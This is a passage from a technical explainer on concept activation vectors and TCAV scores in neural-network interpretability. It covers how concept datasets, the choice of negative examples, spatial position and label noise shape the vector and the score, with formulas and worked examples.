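# Concept datasets for concept activation vectors: label noise, confounded negatives and dataset size

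## What is a concept activation vector, and how does TCAV turn examples into a score?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people can name, such as stripes in photographs or acting in film reviews. To find it, an analyst runs examples with and without the concept through the network and works out how the network's internal numbers shift between the two groups. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) uses this direction to score how much a prediction, such as "zebra", depends on the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both.

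TCAV was meant as an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a single prediction. With a saliency map of a zebra photograph, a person still has to judge whether the stripes or the animal's outline made the difference, and repeat this for each photograph. A CAV comes with a human label, and a TCAV score covers a whole class. The network does not need to have been trained on the label "striped", and nobody has to retrain or alter it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of CAVs beyond scoring, such as studying chess knowledge inside the game-playing program AlphaZero and removing shortcuts that image classifiers learn from flaws in their training data.

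The two groups of examples make up the concept dataset. The positive set contains the examples labelled as showing the concept, and the negative set contains the examples the analyst contrasts them with.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a non-linear function (for instance, replacing negative values with zero), and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A layer's outputs for one input are its activations. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers per input, so each input corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space. In image networks, a layer's activations usually form a grid with several channels, which TCAV flattens into one long list. The final layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logit, which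 is the raw score for that class before conversion into a probability.

Changing one activation in a middle layer by a tiny amount will slightly raise or lower the logit for "zebra". The gradient lists the logit's rate of change with respect to each activation in that layer, and it points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest. Because the later layers are non-linear, the gradient usually differs from one input to the next.

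The function $f_l$ maps an input $x$ to its activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$, the rest of the network, maps those activations to the logit of class $k$. The gradient of that logit with respect to the activations is $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$.

### From two sets of examples to a direction

The analyst starts by choosing examples. For "striped", the positives might be photographs of striped objects and the negatives a batch of random photographs. The sets can be small, and Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from 30 pictures found with a search engine. Positives are normally scarcer than negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, has about 50 examples, whereas random images are available in almost any quantity. Descriptions of the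 method differ on what "random" means. Wenkmann and Garreau draw negatives uniformly from the training data without checking for the concept, while Li's textbook chapter, *Detecting Concepts*, describes random images without stripes. In this report, "random negatives" means random images that have not been checked for the concept.

Next, the analyst runs every example through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. The resulting CAV is specific to that layer, so the choice matters. Kim and colleagues found that simple concepts such as colours were easy to separate in every layer, but objects and people became easier to separate in the later layers.

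The third step is to fit a linear classifier that separates the two clouds of activations. The classifier has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. For each list of activations $a$, it computes the dot product $w \cdot a$ (multiply matching entries, then add up the products), adds $b$, and predicts "concept" if the result is above zero. The points where the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary. The CAV is $w$, the normal to this boundary (a vector at right angles to it), which points to the side of the positives. A CAV taken from a classifier is called a classifier vector; Pahde and colleagues call it a filter-CAV. The usual classifiers are the linear support vector machine and logistic regression, which differ in how they penalise mistakes. Separation is rarely perfect; *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports typical accuracy of 80 to 95 per cent.

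If a linear classifier can accurately sort new striped and unstriped images by their activations, the layer encodes stripes in some form. Only the later steps of TCAV give evidence about whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

There is a simpler way to get a CAV, which involves no classifier. Average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^{-}$$

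Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two sets. The result is a difference-of-means vector, which Pahde and colleagues call a pattern-CAV. It may point in a different direction from a classifier vector computed from the same data, because a classifier also uses signals unrelated to the concept if they help separate the sets. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected value of the difference-of-means vector is the mean of the population the positives are drawn from minus the mean of the population the negatives are drawn from. The negatives therefore affect the direction just as much as the positives do, although analysts usually put far less thought into them.

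Difference-of-means vectors are also used for language models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) computes the vector for a word by taking the model's mean activation on that word in a short fixed sentence, subtracting the average of the same mean over 99 baseline words, and scaling the result to length one.

### From a direction to a score

With the CAV in hand, the analyst turns to inputs of the class under study, such as a folder of zebra photographs. For each one, TCAV measures how the zebra logit would change if the activations moved a very small step along the CAV. This rate of change is the sensitivity:

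$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The subscripts stand for the concept $C$, the class $k$ and the layer $l$, and $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length one. The calculation takes little compute because the right-hand side is one dot product between the gradient and the CAV. In Li's geometric reading, the sensitivity is positive when the gradient and the CAV make an angle of less than 90 degrees, which means a step towards the concept raises the logit, and negative when the angle is wider.

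The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{N_k^{+}}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of inputs with class label $k$, and $N_k^{+}$ is the number of those inputs whose sensitivity is above zero. A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that for 80 per cent of the zebra images, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. It does not mean that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision. Scores near 1 indicate a consistent push towards the class, scores near 0 a consistent push away from it, and scores near 0.5 no consistent effect. Not everyone counts over the same inputs: Pahde and colleagues take the share only among inputs that contain the concept.

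The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity, not its size. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take size into account, and Captum, an open-source interpretability library, reports both kinds. Captum's tutorial *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* uses 120 striped images and 50 zebra images. For one layer, the TCAV score is 1.0 with either of two random negative sets, but the magnitude score is roughly halved, from 2.20 with one set to 1.08 with the other. Conversely, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that when sensitivities are close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV flips their signs, so the TCAV score can swing even though the network's behaviour hardly differs between the two results.

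The choice of layer can also make the score uninformative. If no non-linear function follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every input, and so is the sensitivity. The sensitivity is then positive for all inputs or for none, so any single CAV in that layer must score exactly 0 or 1, as Nicolson and colleagues note. They avoid such layers.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units. The striped photographs have mean activation (2, 1) and the random photographs have mean activation (0, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the CAV (1, 0). The CAV points along the first unit alone because the striped photographs activate that unit more strongly, while the second unit is equally active in both sets. If the two clouds of points are round and equally spread, a linear classifier will draw its boundary halfway between the means,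 where the first activation equals 1, and its normal will also be (1, 0).

Four zebra photographs have the following gradients for the zebra logit.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | (0.2, 3) | 0.2 × 1 + 3 × 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| C | (−0.1, 2) | (−0.1) × 1 + 2 × 0 | −0.1 | no |
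| D | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 × 1 + 0 × 0 | 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph B's zebra logit depends fifteen times as strongly on the second unit as on the first, yet B counts the same toward the score as photograph D, whose logit depends only on the first unit. If the analyst had kept the longer vector (2, 0), every sensitivity would have doubled, but the score would still be 0.75.

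Kim and colleagues also tested the score on real networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They took images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each picture, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the caption would do badly. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the score can reflect what a network uses. However, the concepts were easier to isolate than in most concept datasets, because the experimenters made the caption examples by keeping the caption and shuffling all the other pixels.

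### Two ways to test a score

You can compute a CAV, and then a score, from any two sets of inputs, even random photographs. A single score therefore proves little. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, with the same network and concept, because the random negatives were different.

Kim and colleagues' answer is repetition. They learn the CAV many times over, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random negatives for each run, and check whether the scores stay consistently away from 0.5. The average of the scores is what this report calls multi-run TCAV. The check itself is a two-sided t-test, which sets the distance between the average and 0.5 against the scatter of the runs:

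$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{R}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average score, $s_T$ the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ the number of runs. For ten runs with an average of 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a $t$ of about 7.9, far above the 2.26 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.4, $t$ falls to about 2.0, and the same average is not significant. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, in their case two. In their experiments, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer of an image network, but the test rejected it.

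Other users compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which the analyst trains using one random set as the positives and another as the negatives. The mean score of many random CAVs is the null score. It should be near 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. These deviations from 0.5 average out over many pairs but may not over a few, so with few pairs it is safer to measure the null score than to assume it is 0.5.

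The settings vary. Nicolson and colleagues learn 30 CAVs per concept, all with the same positive examples, and require a p-value below 0.01 in Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads. Google's model-inspection tool LIT uses 15 concept CAVs, 15 random CAVs and a threshold of 0.05, according to LIT's *Components and Features*. Li recommends at least ten random sets.

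LIT's tutorial *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* examines a network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The positive set for the first concept is the 28 sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress". This concept scores about 0.91 for the class "positive sentiment", well above the null score. A second concept, built from sentences that contain "music", fails the test, and LIT shows a warning instead of a score. The failure means that the test detected no effect with these examples, but the concept may still have one.

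Both tests redraw the negatives but, in standard use, keep the same positives, so a quirk that all the positives share will appear in every run and pass both tests.

### Relative CAVs

A relative CAV uses examples of other concepts as negatives instead of random examples, for instance to contrast brown hair with black hair. Kim and colleagues proposed this because related concepts tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions, which makes their separate scores hard to compare. With striped, dotted and meshed textures, the negative set for "striped" is the dotted and meshed images together. Many of the scores in their paper, including those for stripes and zebras, come from relative CAVs.

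For difference-of-means vectors the relation between the two designs is exact. Let $\mu_C$, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_R$ be the mean activations of concept $C$, concept $D$ and a random set. Then

$$(\mu_C - \mu_R) - (\mu_D - \mu_R) = \mu_C - \mu_D$$

The random set cancels, and so does whatever $C$ and $D$ have in common. If both hair sets consist of portraits, for example, the vector no longer includes "face". This also narrows what the score means, because a high score for "striped rather than dotted or meshed" doesn't show whether the network responds to texture in general.

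The LIT tutorial uses a relative CAV for a question about gender. It copies the sentences that contain "actor", replaces that word with "actress" in the copies, and compares the two sets, which are otherwise identical. The result is not significant, which suggests that the review classifier's output depends little on which of the two words a critic used.

### The examples are the definition

In the notes to their published code, Kim and colleagues describe building a "gender" concept from a few examples of "female" and a few of "something not female". TCAV receives the two sets of inputs without the word "gender", and the analyst attaches that label afterwards. Nicolson and colleagues observe that this practice assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes, but a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode "red". The LIT tutorial gives a similar example with a "music"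 concept. If every review that mentioned music were also glowing, the CAV would capture that too, and it would score high for positive sentiment whether or not music influenced the prediction.

In the two-unit example, the score can change even if the network, the zebra photographs and the striped photographs stay the same. Suppose the negatives came from a different pool, whose mean is (0, 3) instead of (0, 1). The striped photographs still have a mean of (2, 1), so the difference of means is now (2, −2), and the CAV points away from the second unit as much as it points towards the first. Photographs A and D still have positive sensitivity, but B and C now both have negative sensitivity, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

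## What must the two example sets satisfy, and does their source matter?

Because the two sets define the concept, a flaw in either one can change what the CAV encodes. A sound concept dataset meets five requirements:

- The labels are correct. Striped photographs among the negatives, or plain ones among the positives, weaken the contrast from which the CAV comes.
- The sets differ, on average, only in the concept. Single pictures may differ in countless ways so long as these differences balance out, but the CAV will also encode any that do not.
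- The examples resemble the network's training data. Otherwise the CAV may reflect peculiarities of the collection that supplied them.
- The positives cover the variety within the concept. A set that shows stripes only on shirts, or only on the left of the picture, gives a narrower concept than its label suggests.
- The layer represents the concept in a form that a linear classifier can find. If it doesn't, the CAV is mostly noise, or it encodes something that tends to accompany the concept.

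### One network, two image collections

Analysts have mostly taken their examples from whichever collections already had concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this habit by explaining the same network twice, once with examples from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with examples from Pascal (10,103 images). The network was a ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on the Places365 photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Broden includes both collections, so anyone who draws examples from Broden may be mixing them.

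For each of 32 common concepts, the team learned one CAV from each collection and computed the cosine similarity of the pair. For vectors of length one, this is their dot product: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They also measured how well each CAV detected its concept in held-out images from its own collection. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. The appendix to the 2022 preprint of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* lists all 32 results, including these six:

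| Concept | AUC with ADE20k (%) | AUC with Pascal (%) | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Car | 96.9 | 90.3 | 0.147 |
| Sky | 98.9 | 79.8 | 0.104 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |

Over all 32 concepts, the mean AUC was 92.0 per cent with ADE20k and 88.1 per cent with Pascal, but the mean cosine between a concept's two vectors was only 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees. The two "ceiling" vectors were the most similar pair, and they were about 75 degrees apart. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units, the size used here, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The average pair is therefore slightly more alike than two random directions, but the two "sofa" vectors are not.

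Ramaswamy and colleagues found that other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. When they labeled single units of the network with the concept each responds to most, 60 of 123 units received very different labels with ADE20k and Pascal. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also fitted a simple regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in an image. The concepts that mattered most for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

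The likely reason is that the collections contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A "bed" CAV trained on Pascal images could therefore overlap considerably with the concept "cat".

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples whose distribution is close to that of the training data, and their preprint describes a way to measure this. The analyst resets the network's final layer and retrains it on the candidate collection to reproduce the original network's predictions. If the two distributions are close, the retrained layer should reproduce those predictions well. For a scene network, it matched the original predictions for 75.7 per cent of images with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent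 with Pascal. In a separate test, a bird classifier retrained on pictures from the same source as its training data reached 89.3 per cent. By this measure, ADE20k is the better choice for the scene network, but still not a close match to its training data.

### Sampling noise or a real difference?

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report how similar two CAVs from the same collection would be. Some of the disagreement could therefore be sampling noise, which would also appear between CAVs from two batches of ADE20k images. More examples reduce this noise: Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random negatives. But adding Pascal images would not remove disagreement caused by differences between Pascal and ADE20k.

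A study of chest X-rays separates the two effects. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, learned CAVs for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from two large collections, NIH and CheXpert. Each CAV came from 250 X-rays with the condition and 250 without. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The team compared single CAVs, and then averages of several CAVs:

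| Vectors compared | Single CAVs | Averaged CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Single CAVs agree poorly even within one collection, so much of the disagreement between collections is noise. Averaging removes most of that noise and raises agreement within each collection to 0.97, but agreement between the collections reaches only 0.41. Maksudov and colleagues take 0.41 as a sign that the concept carries over from one collection to the other, since random vectors score about zero. But 0.41 is also far below 0.97, so a substantial difference remains after averaging. The images may not be the whole cause, because the X-rays in the two collections were also labelled by different procedures.

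Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained separate classifiers for the same visual concept on two categories of data. The two classifiers for a concept were more alike than classifiers for different concepts, but for object orientation their cosine similarity was at most 0.20. In a larger comparison, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for six emotions in three networks that process both images and text. The examples came from seven sources, including generated stories, two collections of real faces and synthetic pictures. Each vector was the mean activation for one emotion minus the mean over all six, with some background directions removed.

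Xing and colleagues then looked at which emotions lay close together, and correlated this pattern between pairs of vector sets. The median correlation was 0.95 when only the network changed and 0.66 when only the source of the examples changed, so the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of network. Even the two collections of real face photographs produced different patterns. One placed disgust near happiness and fear near anger, while the other placed disgust near anger and fear near surprise.

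The same study also found that two vectors can have similar effects even when the cosine between them is low. Within one network, story-based and image-based vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding a story-based vector to the activations while the network processed a photograph of a face shifted the predicted emotion about as effectively as adding an image-based one.

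Part of the explanation is that cosine similarity treats every dimension alike, although activations vary a great deal in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the comparison by the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A^\top \Sigma\, v_B}{\sqrt{v_A^\top \Sigma\, v_A}\,\sqrt{v_B^\top \Sigma\, v_B}}$$

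For classifiers of truthfulness, this weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a classifier trained on one domain worked on another, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

For TCAV, though, the weighted cosine can overstate how closely two CAVs agree, because sensitivity depends on the gradient, which can be large in a dimension where the activations barely vary. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 100 and 0.01, and the two CAVs are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their weighted cosine is 0.998, because nearly all the variation lies in the first unit, where the CAVs are the same. They will therefore sort images almost identically. But if the gradient for a zebra photograph is (0.1, 1), the sensitivity is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 with the first CAV and 0.1 − 3 = −2.9 with the second (scaling the vectors to length one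 would not change the signs).

So a low cosine similarity between the vectors from two sources suggests that the TCAV scores may differ too, and the direct check is to compute the score with each. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors, in one scene classifier, so we can't tell from their result how often the scores would have changed. The problem remains open, and *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes another way to measure the use of concepts, lists dependence on the concept examples and the choice of dataset among the main weaknesses of CAV scores.

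### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain. This conflicts with the assumption that a network that recognises bathrooms by their toilets should detect toilets at least as well as bathrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers for the concepts on ResNet18 features and compared them with classifiers for the target classes, using normalised average precision. This measure is high when images containing the concept rank at the top, and it corrects for some concepts being rarer than others.

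The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the Places365 scenes they are supposed to explain. For a popular collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. The team also compared ten scene classes with the five concepts that an existing method rated most important for each, and every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, higher than all five of its concepts: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

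They conclude that explanations should use only easily learned concepts, calling learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That goes a little too far, because a network can combine many weak signals into a confident decision. It might recognise a bathroom from faint traces of a toilet, a shower and tiles without detecting any one of them reliably. The comparison between scene classes and concepts is also uneven, since the scene classifier learned its classes through full training, whereas only a linear classifier learned the concepts, from features that were already trained. A concept that is hard to learn may still influence the prediction, but a CAV learned for it is less trustworthy.

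*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes two ways a CAV can miss its concept. The layer may hold no linearly readable information about the concept, because the network either never learned it or encodes it non-linearly. The classifier then performs poorly, so the problem is easy to notice. Alternatively, the classifier may pick up something correlated with the concept, which is much harder to notice because it still performs well.

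Even in the easy case, a classifier must be tested on images it was not trained on. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 148 kinds of object, using 50 positive and 50 negative images. Every classifier sorted its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent. When there are far more activations than images, a classifier can nearly always find a boundary that separates the training examples.

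### Where the concept sits in the picture

Variety in the concept's position is easy to overlook. TCAV flattens an image network's grid of activations (height $H$, width $W$ and $D$ channels), so the CAV has a separate entry for every channel at every position. Stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right therefore correspond to different entries.

Nicolson and colleagues showed the effect with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each picture contains four objects of varying shape, colour and texture. They built one positive set with striped objects only on the left and another with striped objects only on the right, and used random pictures as negatives. They could not move the objects in real photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the striped images.

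To see which places a CAV draws on, they put its entries back into the grid and compute the length of the vector at each place:

$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

A CAV's spatial norm at each place in the grid is the length of the vector formed by its channel entries there. Suppose the grid has only a left and a right place, with two channels each, and the CAV's entries are (0.8, 0.6) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are then 1 and 0, and the gradient on the right adds nothing to the sensitivity, whatever its value. Averaging the entries would be less reliable, because large positive and negative entries at the same place could cancel out.

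When the positives were restricted to one region, the spatial norms were high in roughly that region and close to zero elsewhere. When the positives were unrestricted, the norms were even only when averaged over many CAVs, because each single CAV had its own uneven pattern that varied with the random negatives. Averaging over repeated runs can remove these patterns, but not the effect of a position that all the positives share.

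A concept's score can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from the null score. An analyst who wanted to test "stripes" in general, but whose examples all had them on the right, could have concluded that stripes did not matter to the class. Comparing sets that show the concept in different positions can also reveal whether a network treats it differently in each. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, also gave different scores for left and right, though the gap was much smaller.

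The team then applied the method to a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. One concept was "dark borders", blacked-out rectangles at the edge of the picture that could mislead the network. The spatial norms for this concept were high mainly at the top. The team suspected that most of the borders in the examples were there, so they learned new CAVs from images flipped at random, horizontally, vertically or both.

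The new CAVs detected dark borders more accurately, so the original examples were probably lopsided. But the spatial norms hardly changed, and Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly. If so, rearranging the examples would not even out the CAV. The flips also made the scores for the possible confounders significant in more layers, but the results remained inconclusive. For a ruler in the picture, the scores indicated a positive influence on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative influence in another.

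A concept can appear in the same position in all the examples without causing a problem. In the same study, the CAVs for medical concepts relied mainly on the centre of the picture, which is appropriate because the photographs place the lesion there. Problems arise when the concept appears in a different position in the images being analysed.

Another remedy is to sum each channel over the whole grid before fitting the classifier, so that the CAV has one weight per channel and none for position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this raised the average accuracy of classifier vectors from 82.9 to 84.8 per cent. It also made them less sensitive to flips, as the part of a flip's effect that lay along the CAV fell from 1.1 to 0.5 per cent of the total change in activations. Many CAVs for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky, and summing the channels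 still left some of this effect. This is probably because image networks add padding around the picture, which lets the channels carry information about where the edges are.

### The same problem in sound

The experiments on position used images, but the same reasoning applies to sound. Many audio networks take a spectrogram as input, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. If a layer keeps the time axis and the analyst flattens its activations, the CAV has separate entries for the start, middle and end of the clip. If every positive example of "applause" comes from the last seconds of a concert recording, the CAV will encode "applause at the end of the clip", and its score may be low for a class in which applause comes first. Computing spatial norms for each moment in time would reveal this.

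For audio, it is safer to cut clips from longer recordings at random starting points, so that the concept can fall anywhere in the clip. Flipping doesn't work because it changes the sound. A piano note played backwards swells instead of dying away, and inverting the frequency axis swaps high and low notes. The negatives should be cut in the same way as the positives, or the cutting itself will distinguish the two sets. For example, if the analyst pads short recordings with silence, the silence should be as common among the negatives as among the positives.

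Summing the channels over time works as it does for images, with the same reservation about padding. Frequency needs more care because pitch often helps identify a sound. If all the violin examples are high notes, the CAV may encode "high" along with "violin", and the best remedy is to include low violin notes.

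## How do wrong or missing labels change the vector and the score?

Label noise means that some examples are in the wrong set or have missing or incorrect tags. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the mislabelled examples have something in common. Random errors weaken the CAV's signal, which more examples can offset. If the mislabelled examples share a feature, they turn the CAV towards that feature, and adding more examples does not correct this. Simple algebra shows both effects for a difference-of-means vector.

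### Random errors

Suppose that a share $a$ of the positives lack the concept and a share $b$ of the negatives have it. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation of examples that really show the concept, and $\mu_0$ the mean of those that really lack it. If the errors are random, the wrong examples are typical of the group they truly belong to. The positives then have an expected mean of $(1-a)\mu_1 + a\mu_0$, and the negatives $(1-b)\mu_0 + b\mu_1$. Subtracting gives

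$$E[v] = (1-a-b)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The expected vector points the same way as the clean one, but its length is multiplied by $1-a-b$. This factor is the share of positives with the concept ($1-a$) minus the share of negatives with it ($b$).

This description of noisy labels comes from statistics, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) calls it a mutual contamination model. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved a closely related result in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. If every label has the same chance $\rho$ of being flipped, a classifier built from the difference of means changes only in scale, by a factor of $1-2\rho$.

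In the two-unit example, the striped photographs had mean (2, 1) and the others had mean (0, 1). With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.05$, the mean of the positives becomes (1.5, 1) and the mean of the negatives becomes (0.1, 1). The difference is (1.4, 0), which is 0.70 times the clean vector (2, 0). Scaling it to length one still gives (1, 0), so the TCAV score remains 0.75.

That calculation uses expected means, whereas a real concept dataset is a small sample. Each set's average carries some random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Wrong labels shorten the signal but leave this random error about as large as before, so the direction becomes less reliable. To restore the original precision, the analyst needs about

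$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

times as many examples in each set. For a factor of 0.70 this is 2.04, so 50 positives and 50 negatives become about 102 of each. The formula ignores the extra spread that comes from mixing two groups in one set. That spread lies along the line between the two group means, so it affects the vector's length much more than its direction.

The table below calculates this for an invented layer of 512 units. Each unit has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the group means are 4 apart, and each set has 50 examples. The last column is for one input whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the clean direction, and it assumes the analyst redraws both sets for every run.

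| $a+b$ | Factor | Examples needed for equal precision | Typical cosine with the clean direction | Chance that the sensitivity is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1× | 0.66 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2× | 0.62 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2× | 0.53 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4× | 0.40 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 25× | 0.17 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100× | 0.09 | 54% |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough | 0 | 50% |
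| 1.2 | −0.2 | the vector is reversed | −0.17 | 42% |

Small error shares do little harm, but the harm grows steeply as $a+b$ approaches 1. The average score moves towards 0.5 and the scores of single runs vary more, so a real effect is more likely to fail the significance test. When $a+b$ equals 1, the concept is equally common in both sets, so the CAV reflects only noise.

If the two error shares add up to more than 1, the concept is more common among the negatives, and the expected vector points backwards. A score of 0.75 then becomes 0.25. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) therefore requires the shares to add up to less than 1. Without that condition, one could swap the two groups, change the error shares to match, and explain the same data equally well. Somebody has to look at the examples to detect the reversal, because the activations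 alone are not enough. The condition still allows 80 per cent of the positives to be wrong if the negatives are nearly clean, although the factor is then below 0.2.

Repeating TCAV many times removes only part of the random error, because every run reuses the same positive examples and the error they introduce stays fixed. When wrong labels weaken the signal, this fixed error tilts the CAV further, and hundreds of runs may give similar but wrong scores.

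### An accurate annotator can produce a bad positive set

The shares $a$ and $b$ can differ from the annotator's error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show stripes and an annotator mislabels 10 per cent of each kind. The annotator then labels 45 striped photographs and 95 plain ones as striped, so 68 per cent of the 140 positives are wrong. Only 5 of the 860 negatives are wrong. The factor is about 0.32, although nine labels in ten are correct.

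This gets worse as the concept gets rarer, because there are many more plain photographs to mislabel. Checking the 140 photographs labelled positive and discarding the mistakes would raise the factor from 0.32 to above 0.99, without rechecking the other 860.

Published error rates suggest such checks are worthwhile. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 12 per cent of the animal pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, have the wrong label. In some classes the figure is above 90 per cent.

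Text collections have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The models' majority vote contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 per cent. If the errors were equally common in both sets, the factor would be 0.50 using the models' disagreement rate and 0.74 using the speakers' rate.

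### Missing tags and random negatives

Many collections record only that a concept is present, so an untagged example is not a verified negative. A song without the tag "acoustic guitar" may still feature one, because listeners may simply not have tagged it. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022), which learns CAVs from tags that users attach to items such as films, notes that users do not tag every item and that some users do not apply tags at all.

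The share of hidden positives among untagged examples depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of the whole collection that has the concept, and let $r$ be the share of those examples that somebody has tagged. If all the tags are correct, then

$$b = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

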